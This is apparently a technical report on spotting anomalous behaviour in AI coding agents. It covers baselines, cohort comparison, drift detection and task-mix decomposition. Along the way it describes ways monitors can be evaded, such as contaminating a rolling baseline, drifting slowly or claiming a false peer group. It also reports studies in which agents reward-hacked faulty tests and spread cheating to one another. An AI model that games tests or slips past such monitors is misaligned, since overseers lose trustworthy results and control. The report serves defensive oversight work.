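Suppose tool calls and tokens have a correlation of 0.9. A session that is 2 standard deviations above normal on both has a distance of 2.05, barely more than the 2 it would have on either alone. Treating the two as independent would give 2.83. But a session that is 2 standard deviations above normal on calls and 2 below on tokens has a distance of 8.9. Neither value is very unusual by itself, but this agent almost never makes many calls while using few tokens.

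Extreme sessions in the history can also distort the correlations. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a method that estimates the correlations from the most tightly clustered part of the data. It works best with more than five sessions per feature, and they advise other methods for more than about 20 features. Two hundred sessions are enough for the features here, but a new agent's thirty sessions could support only five or six features.

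A simpler method for scores as different as these four is to convert each into a rank among past sessions and keep the most extreme rank. The team then does the same for every past session and checks how often the result was at least as extreme. The past scores overlapped in the same way, so this comparison corrects for the overlap without a formula. With 200 past sessions, however, the team cannot show that a result is rarer than about one in 200. The separate scores are worth keeping because a person can investigate "12 calls to an unknown server" much more easily than "98th percentile".

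### Rolling and frozen references

The team must decide whether to keep updating the history that sessions are compared with. A rolling reference covers the most recent period, such as the last 200 sessions, while a frozen reference covers a fixed period. A rolling reference adapts when the developer's work changes, but it adapts just as readily to misbehaviour, a problem called baseline contamination. Once abnormal behaviour is part of the baseline, later sessions that repeat it look normal.

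Suppose every new session of the invented agent looks like the latest one. After 57 of them, about half the calls in a rolling window of 200 sessions follow the new pattern. The same session that scored 0.088 bits now scores 0.019, although its behaviour has not improved.

Fernandez (2026) simulated this effect in *From Admission to Invariants*. A program drew calls at random from six made-up tools. At first, 75% of calls went to tools labelled safe, 20% to "boundary" tools and 5% to risky ones. From step 50 to step 300, the proportions moved gradually to 15%, 75% and 10%. No call broke a rule, so a rule-based check raised no alarm. A rolling score, based on the divergence between the last 30 steps and the agent's own history, peaked at 0.388 at step 261 and then fell to 0.270. A frozen score, based on the first 50 steps, kept rising and ended at 0.217.

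Fernandez attributes the fall to the rolling reference absorbing the drift. That must happen eventually, as the calculation for the invented agent shows, but the simulation is poor evidence of how much or how fast. The main experiments used a single random seed, and comparing the highest of about 250 noisy values with the last one exaggerates the decline. In another scenario, the tool mix hardly changed and only the delegation chains grew longer, but the rolling score ended at 0.201, so much of the 0.270 could be noise.

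The two scores are also on different scales, so 0.270 and 0.217 can't be compared directly. The rolling score is a plain divergence. The frozen score combines divergence (40%), the average riskiness of the tools (35%) and the depth of delegation (25%), and Fernandez then smooths it over time. The riskiness part does not compare the agent with its past, which helps explain why the frozen score was already 0.154 before the drift began.

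Fernandez repeated the test with six seeds in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the frozen score rose each time. But a mock model chose the tools according to preset probabilities, so the test is weak evidence of how real agents drift. More seriously, none of the scenarios includes a harmless change. A frozen reference would flag a legitimate new project just as persistently as a hijacked agent, and the experiments give no false-positive rate.

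AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* warns, conversely, that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data at the start, then using weekly rolling windows for agents still under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS cites no measurements to support these periods. They may be much too short for a single developer's agent, which at the median Copilot user's pace would have only about eight sessions after a month.

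Keeping both references seems better than choosing one. If a session is far from both, the agent has probably changed recently. If it is close to the rolling reference but far from the frozen one, the change happened some time ago and may have gone unnoticed. The frozen reference should be updated only after a person has reviewed and accepted a change. Flagged sessions should stay out of the rolling reference until somebody has looked at them, but not indefinitely, or the reference would never include legitimate changes.

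### Adding up slow drift

A slow fault or a patient attacker may never produce a session that stands out. A cumulative-sum test looks for small excesses that persist. After each session it updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + *z* − *k*)

Here *z* is the session's standardised deviation score and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The test raises an alarm when the total passes a limit *h*. Common choices are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

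Suppose the invented agent drifts until its sessions score 0.8 above normal. About one normal session in five scores that high, so no single session justifies an alert. But the total grows by 0.3 with each session and passes 5 at the seventeenth. If the scores of harmless sessions were independent and followed a normal curve, the test would raise a false alarm about once in 900 sessions. Real scores don't fit those assumptions so neatly, so the team should check the false alarm rate on its own history.

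The test needs a frozen reference, because a rolling one would gradually pull *z* back to zero. It is also slow for agents that work rarely, since seventeen sessions take two months at two sessions a week. An agent that actively kept its score low while drifting might also escape detection, as Fernandez acknowledges about the frozen score.

### A profile of permitted order and a composite index

There is still little research on detectors of this sort. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) lists three studies under anomaly detection from execution signals. Two other proposals are worth examining because they build the profile in very different ways and neither is based on records of ordinary coding sessions.

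*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of permitted tool order. It arranges an agent's tools in levels by which come first in harmless traces, then cuts the traces into short units that follow those levels. A language model summarises the conditions in which each unit occurs, such as knee or arm pain leading to a referral to orthopaedics. The software gives a yes-or-no result rather than a distance, flagging a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit or breaks the conditions.

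The researchers generated the test data with two agents that follow fixed workflows, one directing patients to hospital departments and the other handling purchase requests. Each agent supplied 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. The harmless traces were short, averaging 4.7 calls for the hospital agent and 9 for the purchasing agent. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the abnormal hospital traces and 280 of the abnormal purchasing traces. The published precision implies about 10 false alarms for the hospital agent and about 21 for the purchasing agent. In a separate test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 deliberately disordered runs of an agent that analyses code for vulnerabilities. This agent also follows a largely fixed sequence of stages.

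These results probably won't carry over to general coding agents. When harmless traces show two tools in either order, TraceAegis puts them on the same level and treats them as interchangeable. A coding agent edits, tests and edits again, so most of its tools would end up on one level and the profile would permit almost any order. TraceAegis is also especially vulnerable to contamination because, by design, new data can add relationships between tools but never remove them. If one bad trace gets into the history, its order of calls is permanently permitted.

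*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures into one number, the Agent Stability Index. The index is a weighted average across four groups of measures: consistency of responses (30%), tool use (25%), coordination between agents (25%) and behavioural boundaries such as output length and errors (20%). The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and later interactions are scored in rolling windows of 50. An index below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

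All the evidence for the index comes from 847 simulated workflows. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems, but that drop reflects how Rath set up the simulation and was not measured in deployed agents. Because of the index's weights, a complete change in an agent's tool use would also not trigger the alarm on its own. If all three tool measures fell from 1 to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm requires a value below 0.75.

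## How is a session compared with similar agents?

The hypothetical agent's latest session was 0.088 bits from its own past, farther than about 97% of its earlier sessions. The team has to look at a cohort of the company's other agents to find out whether they changed too, and the answer depends heavily on which agents the cohort includes.

### Choosing the cohort

A team can group agents by facts already known about them, such as their job, repository, and model and harness version. It can also group them by what they have done.

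Microsoft's software ranks each user's 20 closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share, giving small groups more weight than large ones. Two people on a six-person mailing list probably do more similar work than two people on the all-staff list. For agents, a shared repository should likewise count for more than a model that the whole company uses.

NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the accounts that software uses, advises against grouping these accounts only by department, application or owner, because they often look alike on paper but serve very different functions. One developer might own both a coding assistant and a nightly job that updates libraries, and comparing those two agents would be pointless.

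The alternative is clustering, in which software groups agents whose past behaviour is similar. The security vendor Splunk does this for user accounts and devices. Machine Learning Week's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* describes a proof of concept that did it for AI agents, using more than 30 features and k-means, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups, each centred on its average. Clustering needs no reliable labels, but it can hide the change the team is looking for when groups are updated often, as Splunk's user groups are each day. If an agent drifts and the software moves it to a group that already behaves that way, the agent looks normal again. The team should therefore set the groups using data from before the period it is scoring, and keep them fixed during that period.

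Comparing an agent's assigned group with its behaviour group gives an extra check. In an example from Splunk, five of an IT department's six desktop support workers fall into one behaviour group and the sixth falls into another, so an analyst should find out why. An analyst should do the same when an agent labelled "bug fixing" clusters with the deployment agents.

An agent may also resemble several groups. In *Who Do I Belong To?*, an article for the security vendor Exabeam, Lin (2016) proposes using several peer groups and weighting each by how closely the user's past behaviour matches its members'. This avoids forcing an unusual agent into a single group, but it makes the score harder to explain.

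The model and harness need the most care in choosing a cohort. A cohort that mixes Claude Code and Codex is useless for comparing tool counts until the team sorts both products' tools into common types. Even then, polling slow commands would still inflate Codex's shell count. Keeping the products in separate cohorts is simplest at first.

### A close match or enough members

Every extra requirement makes the peers more similar and leaves fewer of them. Suppose the invented agent's company runs 600 coding agents. Of these, 300 use the same product as that agent, 150 of those have the same model and harness version, and 30 of those do similar work on business software. Only three work on the same repository.

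Three peers are too few for a statistical comparison. An ordinary session would be more extreme than one session from each of them one time in four by chance. With 30 peers, this would happen one time in 31. Estimates of spread are also unreliable in small groups. If the peers' values follow a normal curve, a spread estimated from the MAD is typically off by about half with five peers and about a fifth with 30.

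The 600 agents would give precise statistics, but their tool use would vary so much that almost any session would fall within the normal range. The group of 30 is probably the best choice here. The team can check this without any examples of bad behaviour, by scoring the peers' past sessions against each possible cohort and keeping the cohort that predicts them with the smallest typical error.

### Leaving the scored agent out

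The agent being scored must not contribute to the statistics used to score it. Otherwise it pulls the average towards itself and widens the spread, so it looks more normal than it is.

In a group of *m* agents that includes the one being scored, no agent can have an ordinary z-score above (*m* − 1)/√*m*, however unusual it is. For ten agents the limit is 2.85, so an alarm set at 3 could never go off. This is also why the wrong measurement in Rousseeuw and Hubert's five-value example scored only 1.79, the limit for a group of five.

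One unusual agent distorts a median less than a mean, but it can distort pooled tool counts more, because a busy agent supplies more of the pool. Suppose nine agents each make 2% of their calls to the network and a tenth makes 15%. If all ten are equally busy, the pooled share is 3.3%. If the tenth makes as many calls as the other nine together, the pooled share is 8.5%. The team can avoid this by calculating each agent's share and then taking the median of those shares.

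The team should also leave out close relatives of the scored agent, such as its sub-agents or a second instance that the same developer started for the same task, because they would probably share its problem.

### Usual behaviour and recent change

The team can compare a session with the peers' usual behaviour, or compare how the agent's behaviour has changed with how its peers' behaviour has changed over the same period. The two comparisons can give different results, and the difference is informative.

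For the first comparison, suppose the 30 peers' typical tool mix is 35% reads, 15% searches, 22% edits, 26% shell commands and 2% network calls. (These figures, like all the others for this agent, are invented.) The new session's Jensen-Shannon divergence from that mix is 0.060 bits. It is closer to the peers than to its own past because the peers run more shell commands. Suppose also that peer sessions of about 100 calls usually lie 0.040 bits from the cohort's mix, with a MAD of 0.015. The session then scores

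(0.060 − 0.040) / (1.4826 × 0.015) = 0.9

which is unremarkable for an agent of this kind.

The second comparison asks how far each peer moved from its own past this week. If the median is 0.02 bits and the MAD is 0.01, the invented agent scores

(0.088 − 0.02) / (1.4826 × 0.01) = 4.6

This agent's behaviour changed while its peers behaved as usual. If the peers' median change were 0.08, with the same MAD, the score would be only 0.5. Nearly all the peers would then have changed by about as much as this agent, which suggests a common cause such as a new model.

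Session length can distort this second comparison. Chance alone moves an eight-call session about 0.09 bits from its baseline. If the peers ran mostly short sessions this week, their median could reach 0.08 bits without any real change, and the invented agent would appear to be part of a general shift. Each peer should therefore contribute a session similar in length to the one being examined, and only one, because an average over several sessions would vary less than a single session.

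The size of the change also does not show which types of call changed. The peers could have shifted by 0.08 bits because they ran more tests, while the invented agent shifted by 0.088 bits because it contacted an unknown server. The team has to check whether the same types of call account for both shifts.

### Reading both scores together

| Compared with its own past | Compared with its peers | Likely innocent cause | Possible problem |
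|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | Routine work | Harm that the features miss, or that all the agents share |
| Unusual | Usual | A task the peers often do, or an update that reached everyone | A hijacker who keeps to what the peers normally do, or a faulty update |
| Usual | Unusual | A rare job, or the wrong cohort | A bad setup from the first day, or a contaminated baseline |
| Unusual | Unusual | A new kind of project | A hijack or fault affecting this agent |

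The best reason to look at a session first is that it is unusual compared with both the agent's own history and its peers. A sample query from Microsoft applies the same test to users. It finds failed sign-ins from countries where the user had never connected before and where connections are also uncommon among the user's peers.

The same query works for the invented session, which made 12 calls to an unknown server. If 20 of the 30 peers also contacted that server this week, it is probably a new company service. If no peer has ever contacted it, the session belongs in the last row of the table, even though its tool mix is ordinary for the cohort.

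Requiring both signals would reduce the number of alerts, but it would miss every case in the third row. Lin describes software that instead raises or lowers the risk score of a first-time action depending on whether the user's peers typically do the same thing. This keeps the session on the list, but it also gives some protection to an attacker who knows what the peers do, so the reduction in score should be small for serious actions such as reading login keys.

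### Agents with short histories

A new agent has too few sessions for a baseline of its own. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to finding unusual account activity, sends accounts with a short history down a separate path instead of calculating z-scores for them. Another option is to borrow from the cohort:

estimate = (*n* × own + *k* × cohort) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of sessions the agent has run, "own" is its average so far, and "cohort" is its peers' average. The constant *k* is the number of sessions an agent needs before its own history counts as much as the cohort does. Insurers use the same formula to set premiums for customers with few past claims.

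Suppose the company starts a second invoicing agent. In its first five sessions, its average network share is 0.10, while the cohort's is 0.02. With *k* = 20, the estimate is

(5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.02) / 25 = 0.036

The cohort still supplies 80% of the weight. After 80 sessions at the same rate, the agent's own history supplies 80% and the estimate is 0.084.

The value of *k* is *w*/*b*, the variance within agents divided by the variance between their long-run averages, both calculated from the peers' records. If sessions vary widely but agents' long-run averages are similar, *k* is large, and a new agent's baseline should rely on its cohort's data for a long time.

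To estimate *w*, the team calculates the variance of each peer's sessions and averages the results. Suppose this gives 0.004. To estimate *b*, it calculates the variance of the peers' averages, say 0.00028. This figure is too high, because each average comes from a limited number of sessions and is partly noise. With 50 sessions per peer, the noise adds 0.004/50, or 0.00008. Subtracting it gives a *b* of 0.0002, so *k* is 0.004/0.0002 = 20. With few peers, the result of the subtraction can be negative, which means the data show no lasting differences between agents and the cohort's average is the best estimate.

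The result depends strongly on *k*. If 30% of the variation lay between agents, *k* would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and the new agent's estimate would be 0.075 instead of 0.036. The session datasets don't include that percentage, so the team has to estimate *k* itself. It needs a separate estimate for each feature, because agents may differ a lot in how often they use the network but hardly at all in how often they read files.

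Borrowing data from similar agents helps most when an agent was faulty from the start, because its first sessions are scored mainly against those other agents. This protection weakens as the agent builds up its own history. After 80 sessions, the estimate for an agent with a network share of 0.10 is 0.084, so if that share was a fault, most of the fault is now part of the baseline. Somebody should therefore review the gap between a new agent and its cohort before the agent's own history outweighs the cohort's data.

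### A proposed format and a working system

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format that security teams at different companies could use to exchange baselines and agree on which agents belong to a cohort. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The draft has no standing as a standard, and CyberSecAI, Sharif's company, is the only one behind it. The IETF's tracker listed the April version as an individual document with no stream, meaning that it was not on any route to official publication. The current version, from August, expires in February 2027.

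The most useful idea in it is the attested peer group. A recognised authority signs a list of the group's purpose, members and validity dates, so an agent can't simply declare which group it belongs to. This addresses two attacks that a security team could easily overlook. A hijacked agent might claim to belong to a group in which its behaviour would be normal, or an attacker might create many fake agents that behave alike to redefine what is normal. The signature shows who put an agent in the group but not whether the members behave alike, so the team would still need to check that.

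The draft gives each agent a rolling baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term baseline of 90 days. Software must score the agent against both, and a large gap between the baselines is also a warning sign. These windows may suit a payment agent that acts several times a minute, but a coding agent that runs two sessions a week would usually have none in the past 24 hours and about 26 in the past 90 days.

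Under the draft, each action gets a deviation score from 0 to 1. The score combines the rate of activity, the mix of action types, the likelihood of the chosen tool and agreement with the peer group. Each implementer chooses the weights, so a score of 0.7 could mean different things in different companies' software. The top of the scale is the largest deviation seen during the baseline period, so an action that deviates far more than that would score no higher than one that matches it. The draft includes a worked example of a hijacked shopping agent, but none of the steps in the example uses the peer group, and the draft includes no test results.

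Salesforce is piloting a system that Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of its security team described in a March 2026 conference talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*. According to a written summary based on a transcript, the system covers agents that 55,000 customer organisations build on Salesforce's platform, more than 12,000 of which are active each day. Salesforce can't read the prompts because they belong to customers, so the system relies on records of what the agents do, such as how much data they retrieve and how rarely anyone uses that data.

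The system scores each session at the level of the user, the agent and the organisation. A session that stands out on only one level may be noise. The organisation level serves a similar purpose to a cohort but is broader, since one customer's agents can do quite different jobs. The speakers found that profiling agents within their organisation produced far fewer false alarms than profiling users alone, because an agent's behaviour is more constrained than a person's. Scores for a new agent are still noisy for about the first 14 days.

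The system produces fewer than 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts. That workload is manageable, but a team can get any number of alerts by moving the threshold. The summary does not report how many alerts were correct or how many attacks the system missed. The three levels also overlap, since one large download can raise all three scores.

### When the peers go wrong together

All these methods assume that most peers are behaving properly. This assumption is risky for AI agents because hundreds of them may run on the same model and read one another's work.

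In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads between coding agents. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited workarounds such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the answer it expects. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

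In the team experiments, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code from the previous round. Most entries carried a label, "accepted" if the code had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. The table shows results from several of these experiments for the main model tested, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
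| Shared file contains only honest work | 4% |
| Shared file contains a cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose shared file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone who received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not receive it.

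The effect of an accepted cheat appeared in all the OpenAI models tested and in two small open models, but not in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first of two problems rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the agents under test cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

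Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with planted files, because cheating neighbours were not assigned at random, and some agents may have cheated for the same reason as their neighbours. Vaid also notes that the researchers planted the first cheat in most experiments, and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

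Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller average effect. They ran 420 teams of three agents on similar impossible tasks, with seven models. A scripted fourth agent posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the problem honestly, or said nothing. The cheating rate was 62.9% when the fourth agent said nothing, 66.2% when it posted that it had cheated and 55.7% when it posted that it had reported the problem.

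Differences in study design could explain the gap. Ozer and colleagues' agents each had a different task and read a short chat message, whereas Vaid's could study working code for their own problem. The average also combines very different results from different models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheating rose from 78.3% to 98.3% after the cheating message and fell to 45% after the honest one. All 180 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol cheated whatever the teammate posted, and none of them had read the message. None of the 360 agents running the two Claude models cheated.

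The GPT-5.6 Sol result is at least as troubling for cohort comparison as contagion is. Those agents went wrong in the same way without influencing one another, because they were running the same model under the same pressure. If a team had compared each agent with the rest, none would have stood out, and if one agent had been honest, the comparison would have flagged that one as the anomaly.

Neither study tested a behavioural baseline. Both judged the agents by their finished code, and a cheating session might have ordinary tool counts. But a calculation with the invented agent shows how a shared problem lowers a peer score even when the features reflect it. If the peers' divergences follow a normal curve with a median of 0.02 and a MAD of 0.01, and 30% of the peers then shift as far as the invented agent has, the median rises to about 0.028, the MAD nearly doubles, and the agent's score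 falls from 4.6 to about 2.2. Once more than half have shifted, the median lies among the shifted agents and the score drops close to zero.

### Checks that survive a shared failure

One solution is to add a reference that doesn't depend on what the agents are doing now. A frozen baseline from a period that people have reviewed would reveal a cohort that went wrong later. It would not reveal a habit that the model had all along, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have had. For that, the team needs a fixed standard of correct behaviour. Vaid used one to measure cheating. A program flagged suspicious code, and language models then checked it against a written definition without knowing which experimental condition it came from. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were right, and after a revision at least 99.4% were right in the next six. Whether a submission met the definition did not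 depend on how many other agents had cheated. But somebody has to define the misconduct first, which baselines were supposed to make unnecessary.

Vaid also suggests that a system should label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This would make the record that agents learn from more trustworthy and help keep cheating sessions out of the baseline.

A second approach is to compare the agent with several cohorts that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. If the invented agent resembles others on its own model but differs sharply from agents doing the same work on another model, the model itself may be the cause. In Ozer and colleagues' data, this comparison would have separated the GPT-5.6 Sol agents from the Claude agents if the team had measured whether the code exploited the broken test.

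At least one cohort should also contain only agents that don't share files, notes or messages with the one being scored. This requirement conflicts with choosing the most similar peers. The three agents working on the invented agent's own repository are the most similar to it, but they are also the most likely to have read the same bad example. A company that runs a single model for everything has even fewer options, and might have to rely on the fixed standard.

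The third approach is to set an alarm for the cohort as a whole. In the version of the example where the peers' median is 0.08, the hypothetical agent scores only 0.5, so nobody would investigate it. But if the weekly median had stayed between 0.015 and 0.03 for the past six months, the jump to 0.08 would need investigating, even though no individual agent's score would.

The median moves little until about half of the agents are affected, so it is slow to show a problem that spreads gradually. Also counting the agents that exceed a fixed limit works better. Suppose the team sets the limit so that 5% of the cohort's sessions exceeded it during a reviewed period. Out of 30 peers, one or two should exceed it in a normal week. If 30% of the peers have picked up a bad habit that shows up in the features, nine or more will. The team can then check whether those nine share a repository or a message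 channel, which would suggest that the problem is spreading between them.

A cohort alarm would also go off after every major software update, since a planned change shifts the agents' behaviour at the same time, just as a bad one does. A company that updates some of its agents first would at least have an unchanged group to compare them with.

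## How can a new task be told from a change in conduct?

The invented agent made many more shell and network calls than usual in its latest session, while the behaviour of most of its peers changed little. Before treating this as misconduct, the team should check whether the developer had given the agent a different kind of work.

### Splitting a change into task mix and conduct

Suppose the agent does two kinds of work. It builds features, and it repairs incidents, which are faults in software that customers are already using. Its overall share of any type of call is a weighted sum:

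overall share = Σ (weight of task × share within that task)

Each weight is the task's share of the agent's tool calls, and the task mix is the full set of weights. Shares of sessions would give the wrong answer if incident repairs took more calls per session than feature work. The figures in the table are invented.

| Type of call | Feature work | Incident repair | 90/10 mix | 40/60 mix | Latest session |
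|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 42% | 22% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Search | 21% | 11% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Edit | 21% | 11% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Shell | 15% | 45% | 18% | 33% | 35% |
| Network | 1% | 11% | 2% | 7% | 15% |

A mix of 90% feature work and 10% incident repair matches the agent's past shares of shell and network calls. If the mix shifts to 40% feature work and 60% incident repair, shell calls rise from 18% to 33% and network calls from 2% to 7%, even though the agent does both kinds of task the same way as before.

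The change between two periods has two parts:

change = Σ (new weight − old weight) × old share + Σ new weight × (new share − old share)

The first sum is the effect of the task mix and the second is the effect of conduct. Here the task mix accounts for the whole 15-point rise in shell calls. Economists use a version of this calculation, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) applies it to an AI agent whose scores improved after training. The agent's use of a code tool also rose, from 50.4% of episodes to 79.2%, but most of the improvement came from better results at a given level of tool use.

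When both the task mix and the agent's conduct change, there is more than one way to divide the change in the overall share between them. If the agent also starts using the shell for 55% of its calls in incident repair, the overall share rises by 21 points, to 39%. The formula attributes 15 of those points to the mix and 6 to conduct, but an equally valid version, which uses the old weights for conduct, attributes 20 to the mix and 1 to conduct. The 10-point rise within incident repair is the better figure for detecting misconduct because it doesn't depend on the weights.

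A change in the mix of tasks can also hide misconduct. If the developer stopped assigning incident repairs, the agent's network share should fall from 2% to 1%. If the share stayed at 2%, it would look normal even though the agent had doubled its network use within feature work.

The latest session's tool mix is 0.116 bits from the feature profile but only 0.010 bits from the incident profile, close to the 0.007 bits expected by chance. The mix is therefore unremarkable for an incident repair, but the 12 calls to an unknown server still need an explanation.

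### How varied the work is

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each session from its transcript as one of nine kinds of work. Fixing code made up 26% of sessions, writing new code 25%, and operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, 17%. Planning or exploring made up 14%, data analysis and prose together 13%, and testing code or coordinating other agents 5%.

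Over seven months, fixing code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled, from about 10% to 20%. A baseline from October would therefore reflect a different mix of work from April's.

Even so, a gradual change like this would affect an average agent much less than a new project would affect a single one. Suppose operating sessions had the invented agent's shell share for incident repair, and all other sessions had its share for feature work. The rise in operating sessions would then raise the average shell share only from 19.2% to 21.3%. Anthropic's data cannot show how often one developer's work changes sharply, because the sample averages fewer than two sessions per person. It also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, so it doesn't cover automated jobs.

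Like a new task, a new user can be an innocent cause of a change in behaviour. Claude took about five actions per prompt in sessions with people the model rated as novices at the task, and about 12 with those it rated as experts. The gap appeared within every kind of work, so an agent's behaviour may change even on familiar tasks if a new developer takes it over.

### How much the task explains

Ideally, the team would know what percentage of the variation in tool use comes from the task. Available studies measure parts of this, mostly on benchmarks, but none gives the percentage for agents at work.

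Session length depends on the task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 coding agents on the same 500 bug fixes. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%, but every agent also took more steps on harder tasks. When different agents were compared on the same task, the successful ones took slightly more steps on average, 44.0 against 39.6, though this may be because better agents work longer. A baseline that ignores difficulty would therefore tend to flag hard tasks rather than faulty agents.

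The mix of tools also depends on the task. In *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), calls for reading and analysing code increased with three of the four methods the researchers used to enlarge tasks, while editing increased with only one. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) reports that the same agent, with the same tools, did more close reading when building a feature and more surveying of the code's structure when trying to understand a repository. In real sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that turns averaged 6.3 minutes for requests to write code and 3.5 minutes for requests to explain or test it.

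Yet agents also have habits that persist from task to task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across six agents, the share of steps spent on testing hardly changed with the size of the fix, at 35–37% for strong agents and 12–19% for weak ones. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, trained a classifier to recognise agents by their sequences of actions. It was right 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% by chance, and its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on tasks absent from the training data. Both studies used only bug-fixing benchmarks, however, so they show that habits carry over from one bug to another, which is a much smaller change than from feature work to incident repair.

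Even when the task is known exactly, an agent's conduct varies a lot between runs. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes repeated runs of 27 tasks, with ten runs on a cleaner version of the code and ten on a messier one. Identical runs differed so much that a gap of about 10% between the two versions on a single task could be noise.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as searching email and scheduling meetings. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs scored 0.87 for similarity in the order of tools but only 0.69 for similarity in the arguments passed to them. Vague requests lowered both scores. When both effects are converted to shares of variance, vagueness and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments, while the model accounts for 15% of the variation in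 tool order and vagueness for about 5%. Yagubyan concludes that vagueness affects consistency more than the choice of model does, but bases this on a comparison of two different statistics.

Differences between tasks can also distort comparisons between agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that pooling raw scores from several tasks counts differences between tasks as differences between agent configurations. The same error could affect the formula that lets a new agent borrow from its cohort. If some peers mostly repair incidents and others mostly build features, the estimated variance between agents will be too large, and the new agent's baseline will stop drawing on the cohort's data too soon. The team should estimate that variance within one kind of task.

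### Allowing for the task

The simplest remedy is a separate baseline for each task. If feature sessions and incident repairs have similar lengths, the invented agent's 200 past sessions include about 180 feature sessions and 20 incident repairs. The team then compares the latest session only with the 20 repairs.

Reweighting is more useful for judging a whole week or month. The team weights each task's usual shares by the current task mix and compares the result with what the agent did. With a 40/60 mix, for example, the expected shell share is 33%, so an observed share of 33% is no cause for concern. The expected share is noisier, though, because only 20 past sessions now carry 60% of the weight. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 200 sessions carry about as much information as 53 equally weighted ones.

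Residual scoring suits agents or cohorts that cover many tasks and repositories. The software estimates the typical effect of each task and each repository on a feature, subtracts both, and scores what is left. Suppose incident repairs usually take twice as many calls as the invented agent's median session. The latest session, with 100 calls, is two doublings above the median but only one above the usual count for an incident repair. If the spread is unchanged, its robust z-score falls from 1.35 to 0.67.

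Five tasks in ten repositories would need 50 separate baselines, but a residual model needs only 14 numbers: one average, four task effects and nine repository effects. The model assumes that task and repository effects add together. If incident repair means reading logs in one repository and restarting remote servers in another, a single effect for incident repair will be wrong for both.

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* tests the subtraction step on 16 agent configurations that attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. The software subtracted each task's average from every feature, then tried to match each configuration's profile in some languages to its profile in the others. It succeeded 90.3% of the time, against 6.25% by chance, so the agents' habits were still detectable after the subtraction. In ordinary use, however, 16 agents almost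 never do the same task, so a team would have to estimate the average from similar tasks.

The same study also shows that harmless differences often appear when a team checks several measures. The researchers repeatedly split runs of the same configuration into two halves, keeping the tasks the same, and compared the halves on six measures. At least one measure differed significantly in 31% of the splits, but three or more differed in under 1%. A modest departure on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a change in conduct.

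Some work will match no baseline. The first time the developer asks the agent to move the invoices to a new database, comparing that session with feature work or incident repair would give a precise but meaningless score. The software should report "no matching baseline" instead.

That result should not count as a pass. The team can still check for actions that are sensitive in any task, such as opening login keys, and can use peers that have moved databases before as a baseline. It should also track how often the result occurs, because a sudden increase could mean that the agent has a new job or that somebody has found a way around the detector.

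### Labels that excuse misconduct

All these remedies depend on knowing the task, but inferring the task from what the agent did can hide the change in conduct that the team is trying to detect.

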